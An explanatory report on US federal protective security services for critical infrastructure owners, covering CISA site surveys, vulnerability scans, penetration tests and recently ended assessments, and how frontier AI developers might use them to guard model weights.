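# Government protective security services for critical infrastructure owners, and what they offer frontier AI developers

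## What is critical infrastructure, and does a company need that status to get federal help?

In United States law, critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would seriously damage the country, such as power grids, water works, hospitals and payment networks. Private companies own much of it, and federal agencies have tried to help them protect it since the late 1990s. The agencies now offer a set of standing services. They send advisers to point out weak spots in a site's fences and doors, and they scan companies' internet-facing computers for known flaws. They also sponsor security clearances, brief executives on foreign hackers and send specialists after a break-in.

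The main provider is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress established in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CISA's cyber and physical security services are free, according to the Congressional Research Service's survey *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The services are voluntary, and with few exceptions a company has to ask for them.

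Artificial intelligence is not on the government's list of infrastructure sectors, but AI developers may still be eligible for federal help. Only a few services legally require a company to own critical infrastructure, and even fewer require it to belong to a listed sector. CISA, for example, may give cyber help to any organisation that asks, whatever its industry, though it may also refuse any request.

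### The legal definition

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, and the definition is now codified at 42 U.S.C. 5195c. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these. The definition lists no industries, and it applies to systems and assets rather than companies, so a company can own one critical asset and many ordinary ones. Because it explicitly includes virtual assets, a set of computer files could in principle qualify.

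Congress did not create an office that certifies companies as critical infrastructure. DHS has tried to draw up inventories, with uneven results. Its National Asset Database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, after DHS asked the states for nominations, and included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations individually. Congress tightened the rules in 2007, but the Congressional Research Service reports that doubts about the method persisted for years. A company will usually find no public document that settles whether it is critical infrastructure.

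### The 16 sectors and the agencies behind them

The President sets the critical infrastructure sectors by directive to divide the work among agencies. Each sector has a sector risk management agency, the federal body responsible for working with that sector's companies. Industrial Cyber's *White House releases National Security Memorandum on critical infrastructure security and resilience* reproduces the current list with the agency for each sector.

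DHS, largely through CISA, is solely responsible for eight sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, information technology, and nuclear reactors, materials and waste. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, is responsible for the defence industrial base, the Department of Energy for energy, the Treasury for financial services, the Department of Health and Human Services for healthcare and public health, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water and wastewater. Pairs of agencies share the remaining three sectors. The Department of Agriculture shares food and agriculture with Health and Human Services, and DHS shares transport systems with the Department of Transportation and government services and facilities with the General Services Administration.

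CISA's director serves as National Coordinator for the security and resilience of critical infrastructure across all sectors. In practice, CISA coordinates the other agencies and also provides free services, which make up most of what a company in any sector can order.

### Which presidential directive is in force

A new President can change the sector list because it rests on a directive. Barack Obama set out the 16 sectors in Presidential Policy Directive 21 in 2013. Joe Biden replaced that directive with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) on April 30, 2024, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. Officials had considered adding space and the bioeconomy, but according to a Congressional Research Service brief, *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, NSM-22 kept the same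 16 sectors and responsible agencies.

Donald Trump put NSM-22 under review in March 2025 but did not repeal it. His Executive Order 14239 required officials to re-examine several infrastructure policies, including the memorandum, with the aim of giving state and local governments more of the work. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that the policy documents due under the order were still not available. The White House released its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which the order had called for, that June.

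This administration tends to name the old memorandums it rescinds. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, NSM-25, and its *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* rescinded a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum on the security of government systems. There is no sign of a published order rescinding NSM-22, so the best reading is that NSM-22 and its 16 sectors remain in force in late 2026.

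An administration can leave NSM-22 in force, though, and carry out little of it. In March 2025, while the memorandum remained unchanged, DHS ended the legal framework under which companies and agencies had held confidential talks since 2006.

### Frontier AI developers and model weights

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known American examples. Such a company most needs to guard its models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. The developer cannot recall a copy, and whoever holds one can run the model on their own machines without the developer's usage limits or monitoring, and can remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

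Stolen weights would let a foreign government's intelligence services use a leading model for hacking or weapons research, and search it for flaws they could exploit in American systems that depend on it. A state short of advanced chips would gain the most, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The US government treats such theft as a security matter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, made it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued within days of the order, directed agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

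Developers often keep their weights in data centres that belong to a cloud company, so the "owner or operator" who can invite a government adviser onto the site may not be the developer.

### Three things people mean by designation

In debates about AI, "designation" can refer to any of three government acts, and they have different effects on access to services.

In the strict sense, designation means adding a new sector to the official list. Congress set the procedure in 2021 in 6 U.S.C. § 652a, *Sector Risk Management Agencies*. At least once every five years, the Secretary of Homeland Security evaluates the list, in consultation with CISA's director and the heads of the sector agencies, and recommends any changes to the President. The President has 180 days to review the recommendation, revise the list if he sees fit, and explain to Congress why he accepted or rejected the advice. The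 government must publish any designation in the Federal Register. The Department of Homeland Security (2023) published the first report under this law. The deadline for that first review was mid-2021, so counting five years from then, the next evaluation is due in 2026.

Listing AI as a sector would entitle AI companies, or nearly entitle them, to one service. Under section 665d of title 6 of the U.S. Code, a sector risk management agency "shall" provide specialised expertise to owners and operators in its sector and support that sector's programmes. How useful this is to AI companies would depend on which agency the President picks and how many of its staff understand AI. Listing might also strengthen a company's claim to scarce resources in an emergency, though nothing in section 652a grants such a claim.

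A second usage means treating a company as part of an existing sector, most plausibly information technology. This requires no formal act by the president or anyone else. When CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 on which companies must report cyber incidents, it expected each company to identify the sector closest to its own line of business. An AI developer that sells software and access to computing has an obvious case for belonging to the information technology sector, and few people would place Google DeepMind's parent company in any other. The benefit is modest because DHS, the agency responsible for that sector through CISA, could already help the developer on request. The developer gains only a claim on the agency's sector expertise.

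The third act is placing a company on a priority list. The best known is the section 9 list, named after section 9 of Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in February 2013. Every year, the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects, and tells the owners in confidence. This status does bring a benefit, because the same order told DHS to speed up security clearances for staff at infrastructure companies and to put section 9 companies first. However, the order forbids the Secretary to list commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services, and a chatbot sold to the public looks very much like one or the other. An AI developer would probably have to qualify through something else it operates, such as a data centre that other vital systems depend on.

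NSM-22 extended the idea by directing CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure could cause cascading damage across the country. Agencies are meant to use the resulting list to decide where to send risk information and "other operational resources". As with section 9, a listed company gets priority for services that others may also request.

A priority list helps a company only if the agencies that offer help use it, and lists of this kind have a mixed record. DHS keeps a separate classified list of the most critical individual assets, which had 1,404 entries in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. According to the Congressional Research Service, people who were supposed to use that list, including some at CISA, told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, in 2022 that the results were of little use.

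Since June 2026, Executive Order 14409 has allowed the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to apply a separate label, "covered frontier model", to a model whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The label applies to the model and does not change the developer's infrastructure status. In the order, the White House refers to "the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure" as two groups, with the second mostly receiving tools built by the first.

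### Who may ask CISA for help

Congress gave CISA very broad authority to provide cyber help. The key provision, section 659 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, covers the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, the operations centre through which CISA does this work. On request, the centre provides technical assistance, risk management support and incident response to "Federal and non-Federal entities". A non-federal entity is anyone outside the federal government, such as a bakery, a university or an AI laboratory. The section does not require the recipient to own critical infrastructure.

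Other parts of section 659 also allow CISA to help companies outside critical infrastructure. CISA must keep teams that hunt for intruders in networks and help victims recover, and those teams serve non-federal entities "including across all critical infrastructure sectors". The word "including" means that entities outside those sectors are eligible too. CISA may enter an information-sharing relationship with any consenting non-federal entity, and it must offer a standard agreement for this on the department's website. During an emergency, the Secretary may give an outside organisation temporary access to the centre. Section 652 also requires CISA's director to provide education and training to non-federal entities on both cyber and infrastructure security.

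Some provisions are narrower, which matters most for physical security. Section 659 covers assistance with cyber risks and incidents, so CISA can't rely on it to inspect a building's gates. For that, it has to use section 652, which requires the CISA director to provide analysis, expertise and technical assistance on request to "critical infrastructure owners and operators", and authorises DHS to assess the vulnerabilities of critical infrastructure. Section 655, on cybersecurity, is similarly limited. It provides for warnings and crisis support, on request, to private companies that run "critical information systems".

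Eligibility for continuous monitoring is narrower still. CISA can watch a company's network around the clock for signs of attack, but section 659 describes this service for critical infrastructure entities whose industrial control systems support national critical functions. Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical equipment. CISA's list of 55 national critical functions includes supplying information technology products and services. A large AI data centre uses industrial control systems for its power and cooling. A developer could argue that these systems support a national critical function, but CISA could reject that argument.

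CISA can also warn a company that has not asked for help. If it finds a vulnerable device on the internet and cannot tell who owns it, the director may subpoena an internet provider or similar firm for the owner's identity. The subpoena power, too, covers only devices related to critical infrastructure, and it excludes home computers and consumer gadgets.

None of these narrower provisions makes membership in one of the 16 sectors a condition. They apply to "critical infrastructure" under the 2001 definition, which is based on consequences. A company outside every listed sector can therefore own critical infrastructure in the legal sense and qualify. The clearance statute can also cover people from other companies if the Secretary finds them appropriate. The sector agencies' duty to share expertise is the only provision that depends on sector membership, and it requires them to help companies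 in their sectors without forbidding them to help others. No service considered here is legally closed to a company merely because its industry isn't listed.

Section 659 gives no company a right to help, whether or not it is critical infrastructure. Assistance is at the director's "sole and unreviewable discretion", so a company cannot go to court over a refusal, and helping one company does not oblige CISA to help another. Infrastructure status can still matter in practice, because Congress told the centre to set its priorities by level of risk. When requests exceed staff, CISA has a statutory reason to serve a power company before an AI start-up, or to serve the AI company first if it judges that company to be the greater risk.

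How often CISA has to make that choice depends on its staffing. In October 2026, while rebuilding after staffing cuts, it adopted a strategy with a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The review and the accompanying focus on infrastructure threats could narrow what other companies receive, even if the law doesn't change.

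AI developers also have a route to federal help that doesn't require critical infrastructure status. In NSPM-11, the White House told the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure leading AI technology. The memorandum doesn't require those companies to belong to a particular sector.

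### The services and their formal conditions

The table lists only the formal conditions. CISA can refuse to provide cyber help under section 659 even to a company that meets the condition for it.

| Service | Who gives it | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on a site's physical security, from a protective security advisor (a CISA field employee) | CISA | A request from an owner or operator of critical infrastructure; no listed sector required |
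| Cyber Hygiene: scans of internet-facing systems for known weaknesses | CISA | A request; open to any non-federal entity |
| Deeper cyber assessments | CISA | A request; open to any non-federal entity |
| Continuous network monitoring | CISA | Critical infrastructure with industrial control systems that support a national critical function |
| Training | CISA | Open to any non-federal entity |
| Security clearances for people with no classified contract (Private Sector Clearance Program) | DHS | A role at an infrastructure company or sector body, or a finding by the Secretary that the person is appropriate |
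| Threat briefings | FBI and intelligence agencies | No sector requirement; classified briefings require a clearance |
| Confidential talks in the ANCHOR-CI advisory councils, which DHS set up in July 2026 | DHS, with other agencies | A place on a council |
| Exchange of threat information through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) | Industry bodies, with agencies as partners | Membership, on each center's own terms |
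| Specialised sector expertise | The sector risk management agency | Ownership or operation of infrastructure within that agency's sector |
| Asset response: help for the victim of a cyber incident | CISA | A request; open to any non-federal entity |
| Threat response: investigation of the attacker | FBI | No infrastructure status required |
| Partnerships to secure leading AI technology | Departments of War and Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA | A willing private company; no infrastructure status required |

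## What does a CISA protective security advisor do for a site?

CISA's protective security advisors visit sites, look for weaknesses in physical security and suggest fixes. Owners don't have to follow the advice. Advisors also run training, help protect large events such as the Super Bowl, and nominate infrastructure staff for security clearances. During a disaster, they act as liaisons between infrastructure owners and government officials. CISA said in 2020 that advisors made some site visits with the FBI.

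### The first visit and the short assessment

An owner can request an assist visit by emailing CISA. According to CISA's *Assist Visits*, the advisor explains why the facility matters, how it fits into its sector and which federal services it can use. This first meeting is mainly for introductions and training, and an assessment often follows.

The Security Assessment at First Entry (SAFE) is the shorter of the two main assessments. The advisor tours the site, then meets its managers to discuss security, emergency preparedness and business continuity (plans for keeping the operation running through a disruption). The owner gets a written report with options for reducing threats to the site.

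In a slide presentation on its advisors, CISA says SAFE suits all facilities, including rural county fairgrounds, small health clinics and houses of worship. Few of these could meet the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, so advisors evidently do not apply it strictly. An AI developer's office should have little trouble getting a SAFE visit if an advisor has time.

### The full survey

The Infrastructure Survey Tool is a web-based questionnaire that the advisor completes with the owner's staff, typically over two full days. The advisor meets the managers responsible for security, operations, utilities and cybersecurity. According to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2012), the questionnaire then covered more than 1,500 variables.

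Many of the questions concern the site's outer defences. The advisor records the type and height of the fence and how much of the site it encloses, along with gates, vehicle barriers, parking, lighting, doors, windows and air-handling systems. Other questions cover how people get in, what the cameras and intrusion alarms monitor, and how the guard force is staffed, equipped and trained. The advisor also asks whether the site has a security manager, a written security plan, background checks and rules for handling sensitive information.

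The survey also covers dependencies, the outside resources that a site needs to operate. These include electricity, natural gas, water, wastewater services, communications, information technology, transport and critical products such as fuel. For each, the advisor asks what backup exists and how badly operations would suffer without the resource.

*Protective Measures Index and Vulnerability Index* (2013), a report from the federal government's Argonne National Laboratory, explains how the survey's designers tried to make its results consistent. Advisors answer factual questions, such as whether a fence surrounds the facility, instead of rating the perimeter from one to five. Where protection varies, they record the weakest point, so one poor stretch determines the answer for the whole fence. Analysts then check the answers in several rounds before Argonne calculates the scores.

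### How the two scores work

The Protective Measures Index measures how well a site is protected against attacks and other disruptive events. The Resilience Measurement Index measures how well it can limit the damage and recover. Both run from 0 to 100. Argonne published the methods in 2013, and the questions and weights may have changed since then, but CISA (2025) still listed both scores among the survey's products.

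The Protective Measures Index has five components: physical security, security management, the guard force, information sharing, and recent security activity such as earlier assessments. Argonne divided these into 25 subcomponents and most of those into smaller items, 64 in all. At every level, the score is a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × item score 1) + (weight 2 × item score 2) + …

Argonne set the weights by asking security specialists, most of them protective security advisors, to rank the items in each group by how much they contribute to protection. The top item received 100 points and the others fewer. Each item's weight is its points divided by the group's total, so the weights in each group add up to 1.

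Argonne illustrates the method with security exercises. A full-scale exercise with outside responders, such as police, received 100 points. Documenting the results and reporting corrective actions to executives received 74.3, a smaller functional exercise with outside responders 70.1, and a tabletop discussion with them 46.9. Dividing by the total of 291.3 gives the full-scale exercise a weight of about 0.34 and the documentation about 0.26. A site that does only those two things scores about 60 out of 100 for exercises, which counts for a small part of its security management score.

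For the Resilience Measurement Index, Petit, Bassett, Black and colleagues (2013), in *Resilience Measurement Index*, describe the same method with four components:

- **Preparedness** covers awareness of hazards and plans for emergencies, business continuity and cyber incidents.
- **Mitigation measures** include protective construction, an alternate site, and backups for power, water and other outside resources.
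- **Response capabilities** cover the site's own emergency staff and its arrangements with police, firefighters and medical services.
- **Recovery mechanisms** include agreements to restore services and the time the site needs to resume full operation.

Owners see both scores on an interactive dashboard, next to the lowest, average and highest scores of similar sites that have taken the survey. The comparison matters because a score of 55 could be strong for one kind of facility and weak for another. Owners can also enter a possible change, such as fencing the whole site, and see how much the score would rise.

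Argonne warns that the survey is neither a vulnerability assessment nor a risk assessment, and that even a score of 100 would not mean protection against every threat. Because the total adds up the items, a strength such as better lighting can also offset a weakness such as poor background checks, although an intruder needs only one way in. Owners will therefore learn more from the scores for individual items than from the total.

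### The report, exercises and bomb-threat training

After the survey, the owner receives the dashboard and a written report. According to CISA's *Infrastructure Survey Tool* (2023), the report describes the site's possible vulnerabilities and gives options for reducing them. In 2012, GAO found that the survey gave owners scores but no such options. Owners who wanted options then had to volunteer for a separate vulnerability assessment, which could take up to three days. Owners can ask the government to protect the information they submit from public disclosure.

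The advisor can also arrange exercises to test the site's plans. In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through an emergency, while in a full-scale exercise staff act it out. CISA supplies templates for the exercises and can help plan and run them. Its standard scenarios include a gunman, a bomb, a vehicle driven into a crowd, ransomware and an attack on industrial control systems.

CISA's training for owners covers bomb threats, bombing prevention, insider threats and hostile drones. Their staff can take courses online or attend a presentation on site. The bomb-related training may end, because the Trump administration's fiscal year 2027 budget request proposed ending all funding for CISA's bombing prevention work, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and communications professionals.

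### The survey applied to an AI data centre and an office

Suppose a developer keeps its model weights in a data centre run by a cloud company, and its researchers work in a rented city office. The cloud company would have to request a survey of the data centre. The developer could request one for its office, but it would need the landlord's help to answer questions about a shared lobby or garage. The table shows what an advisor might look for at each site.

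| Survey topic | AI data centre | Developer's office | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter and vehicles | Gaps in the fence; how close a truck can get to the building or substation | Street parking next to the building; no fence | Physical attack |
| Entry control | Whether contractors can reach server rooms unescorted | Whether visitors can follow staff through a locked door | Theft of weights |
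| Staff checks and sensitive information | Checks on technicians who handle storage drives | Checks on staff and cleaners who work near computers with access to weights | Theft of weights |
| Guards and monitoring | Cameras and alarms on server rooms, loading docks and cooling equipment | Whether anyone responds to an alarm at night | Theft and physical attack |
| Power, water and communications | Hours of backup power; whether cooling needs outside water; whether all data cables follow one route | Whether staff can work elsewhere | Outage |
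| Recovery | Time to replace a large transformer; share of the work another site could take over | Time to reopen or move | Outage |

The findings on entry control and staff checks matter most for weight theft. A thief who comes in person has to reach a machine that stores the weights, or a computer whose user has access to them. Someone with a valid badge may be able to do either without breaching the fence. The advisor will ask which areas are most significant, and the owner should name the rooms that hold weights, backup copies or encryption keys, because the survey could otherwise concentrate on the generators and the front gate.

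An outage would interrupt training and customer service, but it would not by itself give anyone the weights. Power loss becomes a theft risk if it disables locks, cameras or alarms. The dependency findings are still useful to a data centre operator, because a large AI site uses a lot of electricity and may rely on outside water for cooling. Such a site cannot get a full score for dependencies, because that would mean needing none of the eight outside resources.

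A thief could copy model weights over a network without visiting either building. The survey has a section on cyber vulnerability, but CISA does not list it among the sections that compare a site with similar ones. Since 2014, cybersecurity advisors have used a separate survey that covers an organisation's cyber controls and incident response, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Cyber Protection and Resilience Index*. A developer worried about weight theft would need that kind of review as well.

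A developer could also take false comfort from the scores. For every sector, Argonne National Laboratory collected weights for a general threat, an improvised bomb and a vehicle bomb, while weights for other threats were optional. Keeping vehicles away from a building helps against a truck bomb, but not against a dishonest technician. The comparison group may also mislead, because an AI data centre could score above the average for ordinary data centres and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

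A low score is not always a problem. Argonne scored the measures that New York City's police recommended for high-risk buildings. They received 83 for security management and 94 for the guard force, but physical security was the weakest component, partly because the guidance did not include fences. An office in a city will often lack a fence too. If the city owns the street parking, Argonne suggests that the site's owner note the weakness and consider other measures, such as more cameras facing the street.

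### How many sites advisors reach

DHS had 88 advisor positions across the country in July 2011. According to GAO, advisors made 2,946 outreach visits in fiscal years 2009 to 2011, and DHS completed 2,195 surveys (roughly eight a year for each position) and 655 vulnerability assessments.

These figures are about 15 years old, and the advisor force may have grown or shrunk since. MeriTalk reported that CISA as a whole had lost many staff by January 2026, when it had 2,389 employees. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 would also shrink the nationwide force of security advisors.

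DHS told advisors to approach the highest-priority sites first, but only 1,050 of the 2,946 outreach visits were to sites on its priority list. GAO could confidently match 135 of the 2,195 surveys to that list, and another 106 were possible matches. Poor records explain some of the shortfall, since the same site could appear under different names or addresses. Even so, the visit figures show that advisors spent much of their time on sites without priority status, which is encouraging for an AI developer that isn't on the list.

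### Whether owners act on the advice

The best evidence comes from 2011, when advisors asked the owners of 610 surveyed sites what they had changed. GAO reports that 126 sites (21%) had completed security improvements, and that the owners of 102 of these, about one in six of the 610, credited the survey. Owners of 250 sites had improvements planned or under way, but DHS did not record whether the survey had prompted them.

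That result is modest, and the data behind it are weak. Owners reported their own changes to the advisors, and the figures include no comparison with sites that had never had a survey. The figures also don't measure whether the changes made a site harder to attack. The most common improvements were in physical security and information sharing, and just joining a working group could count as an improvement in information sharing.

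Timing may have made the survey look less effective than it was. DHS meant to contact owners 180 days after a survey, but did so for only 208 of the 522 sites that were due. The other 402 responses came from sites surveyed earlier. GAO interviewed representatives of ten high-priority sites, and six said 180 days was long enough for only the most basic improvements.

DHS often delivered results to owners late. In fiscal year 2011, it missed its 30-day deadline for 60% of survey dashboards and its 60-day target for 84% of vulnerability assessment reports. One site had not received its dashboard ten months after the survey, and its representative did not know that one was due. Among the high-priority sites GAO interviewed, eight had received a dashboard or report, and six of those had used it to support proposals for security spending.

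GAO recommended that DHS set a schedule for faster delivery and consider asking owners why they did or did not make changes. DHS agreed, though officials had worried that too many questions would damage advisors' relationships with owners.

Cost is one likely reason for inaction. An advisor told GAO that some owners were less inclined to make improvements because of the expense, and a site representative said that security was a top priority for management "until budget time". GAO's *Federal Facilities* (2023) reports that many government agencies also do not make the security improvements that the Federal Protective Service recommends for their buildings, citing cost or feasibility. A leading AI developer can afford better locks or more guards more easily than a small water utility can, but if it rents its data centre, it still has to persuade the operator to make the change.

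## What do CISA's scans and cyber assessments cover, and which are still offered?

As of late 2026, CISA still offers its free Cyber Hygiene service, which scans an organisation's internet-facing systems for known weaknesses. It also appears to offer scans of web applications and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with the owner's permission. In September 2026, after losing about a third of its workforce, CISA ended six other assessments in which its field staff helped organisations examine their own cyber defences.

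### How Cyber Hygiene works

To join, a company emails CISA, signs its paperwork and sends a list of the internet addresses it wants scanned. CISA confirms a schedule and notifies the company before the first scan. According to CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services*, scanning typically starts within three business days of sign-up, and reports follow within two weeks.

CISA invites governments and critical infrastructure organisations to enrol, although the law lets it help others too. To enrol, an AI developer would probably only need to explain what it runs and why it belongs in the information technology sector.

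The service covers public, static IPv4 addresses, which are addresses in the internet's older numbering format that outsiders can reach and that do not change. An AI developer may find it harder to list its addresses than a water utility with a few fixed servers, because cloud systems often use addresses that change or that the cloud provider controls. CISA scans only the addresses a company lists, so it will miss a forgotten test server at any other address. If the company lists a whole block of addresses, CISA may find machines in it that the company had lost track of.

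Each scan has two stages, according to a conference presentation by CISA (2023). CISA first uses Nmap to try each address's ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections, and record which programs respond. It then runs Nessus, a commercial scanner, to check those systems for known flaws. The results also list software its maker no longer supports and risky services, such as a remote-control program that anyone on the internet can reach.

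CISA scans again sooner when it finds more serious flaws. According to a CISA fact sheet, it waits 12 hours after finding a critical flaw, 24 hours for a high-severity one, four days for medium and six for low. If it finds nothing, it waits seven days. The schedule works well for confirming repairs, since a company that fixes a critical flaw at noon should have the result by midnight. New mistakes can take longer to detect. If an engineer accidentally opens a database to the internet the day after a clean scan, CISA may not notice for six days, during which an attacker may find it.

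The company gets a weekly report of all findings, with recommended fixes. CISA also sends separate alerts about urgent findings, such as risky services and flaws on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA added 257 entries to that list between January 2025 and February 2026.

*Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency(CISA) Cyber Hygiene scan services* (Smith, 2021), written by a university employee who had used the service for almost a year, describes it as essentially Nessus with a good weekly report. A frontier AI developer can buy Nessus or something better, but it may still benefit from a second check and from CISA's authority. Smith found that colleagues fixed problems a little faster when told that DHS considered the problems critical.

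### Web application scanning

The second part of Cyber Hygiene checks websites and other browser-based programs for coding and configuration mistakes, including those on the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of the most serious risks to web applications. The company gets a detailed report each month and can ask for others in between.

For an AI developer, the obvious candidates for scanning are its public chatbot site, its customer account pages and any staff login page that outsiders can reach. A flaw in one of these could expose customer data or give an attacker a way into the developer's systems. Whether the attacker could then reach the model weights would depend on how well the developer separates its internal systems, which the scan does not test.

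CISA listed web application scanning in September 2025, and it was not among the six services that CISA ended a year later. CISA also promoted the address scans to water utilities in February 2026, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Vulnerability Scanning Testimonial Fact Sheet*. In September 2026 it disclosed plans for a new contract worth more than $100 million for cyber assessment and hygiene support, as GovCon Wire's *CISA Unveils Plan for Follow-On Integrated Cyber Assessment Support Contract* reports. Some or most of that money may go to scanning federal networks, but CISA would be unlikely to seek years of support if it were about to end its scans.

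### Penetration tests

A penetration tester exploits the weaknesses that a scanner only reports, to find out what else an attacker could reach. Testers can combine several small weaknesses that each look harmless in a scan report. If the owner agrees, they can also try to trick employees or start from inside the network. For a developer worried about theft of model weights, penetration testing is the most useful of CISA's assessments, because the developer can set the weights as the target.

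The tests are also scarce. The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut $19.3 million from the programme. According to the budget document, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, this would reduce the number of tests by about 60%, or "potentially 240 fewer". Those figures imply a fall from roughly 400 tests to roughly 160. CISA was scanning 7,791 organisations in August 2024, so 160 tests would be about one for every 49 organisations scanned.

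The request is a proposal to Congress, and it would shrink the programme without closing it. Penetration tests were also not among the six assessments that CISA ended in September. A developer can therefore still ask for one, but it will probably have to compete for a place, and CISA has good reason to favour applicants that cannot afford a private tester.

The same request would cut spending on CyberSentry, CISA's continuous monitoring programme, by 75%. CISA said that better technology would let it spend less.

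### Whether the scans make organisations safer

CISA says organisations using Cyber Hygiene typically reduce their "risk and exposure" by 40% within 12 months, but it does not explain how it measured either.

In a study published in January 2025, CISA examined scan results for enrolled critical infrastructure organisations from August 2022 to August 2024. It wanted to see how far they were adopting its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a voluntary list of basic security measures. It found fewer exposed services and faster patching over the two years.

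Enrolment doubled over the same period, from 3,874 organisations to 7,791. The increase was 101%, not the 201% that some press reports gave, which is the final number as a percentage of the first.

That growth makes the improvement hard to interpret, because at least half of the organisations in the final group were not in the original one. If the original members averaged ten exposed services each and the newcomers averaged four, the overall average would fall from ten to about seven without anyone fixing anything. Newcomers with many unfixed flaws could also hide real progress among the original members.

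Enrolment is also voluntary. A company that signs up for free scans may have just hired a security manager or had a security scare, and might have improved its security anyway. Over the same period, software makers were automating more of their updates and CISA was publicising the flaws that attackers were using. Because CISA studied only enrolled organisations, it could not separate the effect of its scans from these trends.

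CISA could easily run a better test by comparing organisations that enrolled early with similar ones that enrolled a year later, over the months when only the first group was receiving reports. Anyone can scan the public internet, so researchers could also track comparable organisations that never enrolled.

The scans probably help somewhat, but how much is unknown. An owner who learns about an exposed server can close it, and Smith's experience suggests that a federal warning gets owners to act sooner. The study also measured exposure, not break-ins, so even a large causal effect would not show how many attacks the scans prevented.

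### What an outside scan cannot see

Cyber Hygiene is good at finding old, exposed equipment. CISA's then acting director told Congress in February 2026 that attackers increasingly exploit devices at the edge of a network that no longer get security updates. A frontier AI developer should have few of these devices, and the scans don't cover most of the likelier ways it could lose its weights.

An employee with access to the weights can copy them using his ordinary permissions, without exploiting a flaw in a public server. CISA's scans would not detect this, because the copying does not change the company's internet-facing systems. An outsider who logs in with a stolen password is nearly as hard to detect. CISA can check the login page for known flaws, but the page may be fully patched, and CISA does not know who is using it.

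Scanners also look for flaws that someone has already catalogued. A foreign intelligence service may know of others that neither the software's maker nor CISA has discovered, and a scan would miss them. AI models have become good at hacking, which makes new flaws easier to find and gives defenders less time to repair old ones.

The scan can also miss attacks that come through suppliers. It does not check the contents of software updates, so it would not find malicious code hidden in an update to software the developer trusts. Nor does it cover the network of a contractor whose addresses are not on the developer's list, so it would not detect a break-in there.

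Most of what protects the weights is inside the company. A developer needs to know how many people and machines can read the files, whether the files are encrypted, who holds the keys and whether anyone would notice a very large transfer out of the network. CISA cannot check any of this by scanning from the internet, so a developer could receive a clean weekly report even if hundreds of its employees could take a copy of the weights.

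### The six assessments that CISA ended

CISA's regional staff used to help with some of these inside questions. On September 1, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that the staff would stop carrying out six kinds of assessment. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University lists the six in a summary with the same title.

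| Ended assessment | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Review | Whether the organisation could keep its essential services running through a cyber attack |
| Cyber Resilience Essentials survey | The basic practices behind that resilience |
| Ransomware Readiness Assessment | How well it could prevent and recover from an attack that locks its data for ransom |
| Incident Management Review | How it detects, handles and learns from cyber incidents |
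| External Dependencies Management Assessment | Risks from suppliers and other outside parties |
| Cyber Infrastructure Survey | Its cybersecurity controls |

The Cyber Infrastructure Survey was the cyber counterpart of the site survey that protective security advisors carry out. An AI developer that invites an advisor to inspect its data centre can therefore no longer get a matching review of its networks from CISA's field staff. Developers have also lost the assessment of external dependencies, which matters because most of them rely on cloud companies, chip suppliers and contractors.

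The six helped an organisation find gaps in its practices, such as a missing incident plan or an unvetted supplier. None was designed with model weights in mind, and none would have shown that a developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Most large developers have security teams that can find such gaps themselves or pay someone else to, while a small water utility often has neither the staff nor the money.

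CISA said it was ending the assessments to reduce redundancy and would direct organisations to its Cybersecurity Performance Goals instead. *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a new version issued that December, describes the goals as measurable actions for reaching a "foundational level" of security. This fits what the agency had been saying for months. In January 2026, Madhu Gottumukkala told Congress as acting director that CISA was "eliminating duplication", but he also counted free cybersecurity assessments for state and local governments among its achievements (*Testimony of Dr. Madhu Gottumukkala*, 2026).

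Critics reply that a list of goals cannot replace a person who looks at one organisation's systems and says what to fix first. They also doubt that small operators can afford a commercial substitute. Some critics have a commercial interest. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) quotes an executive at the security firm Suzu Labs, who apologised to people he had told to use the free services. He is slightly more credible because he had been sending potential customers to the government.

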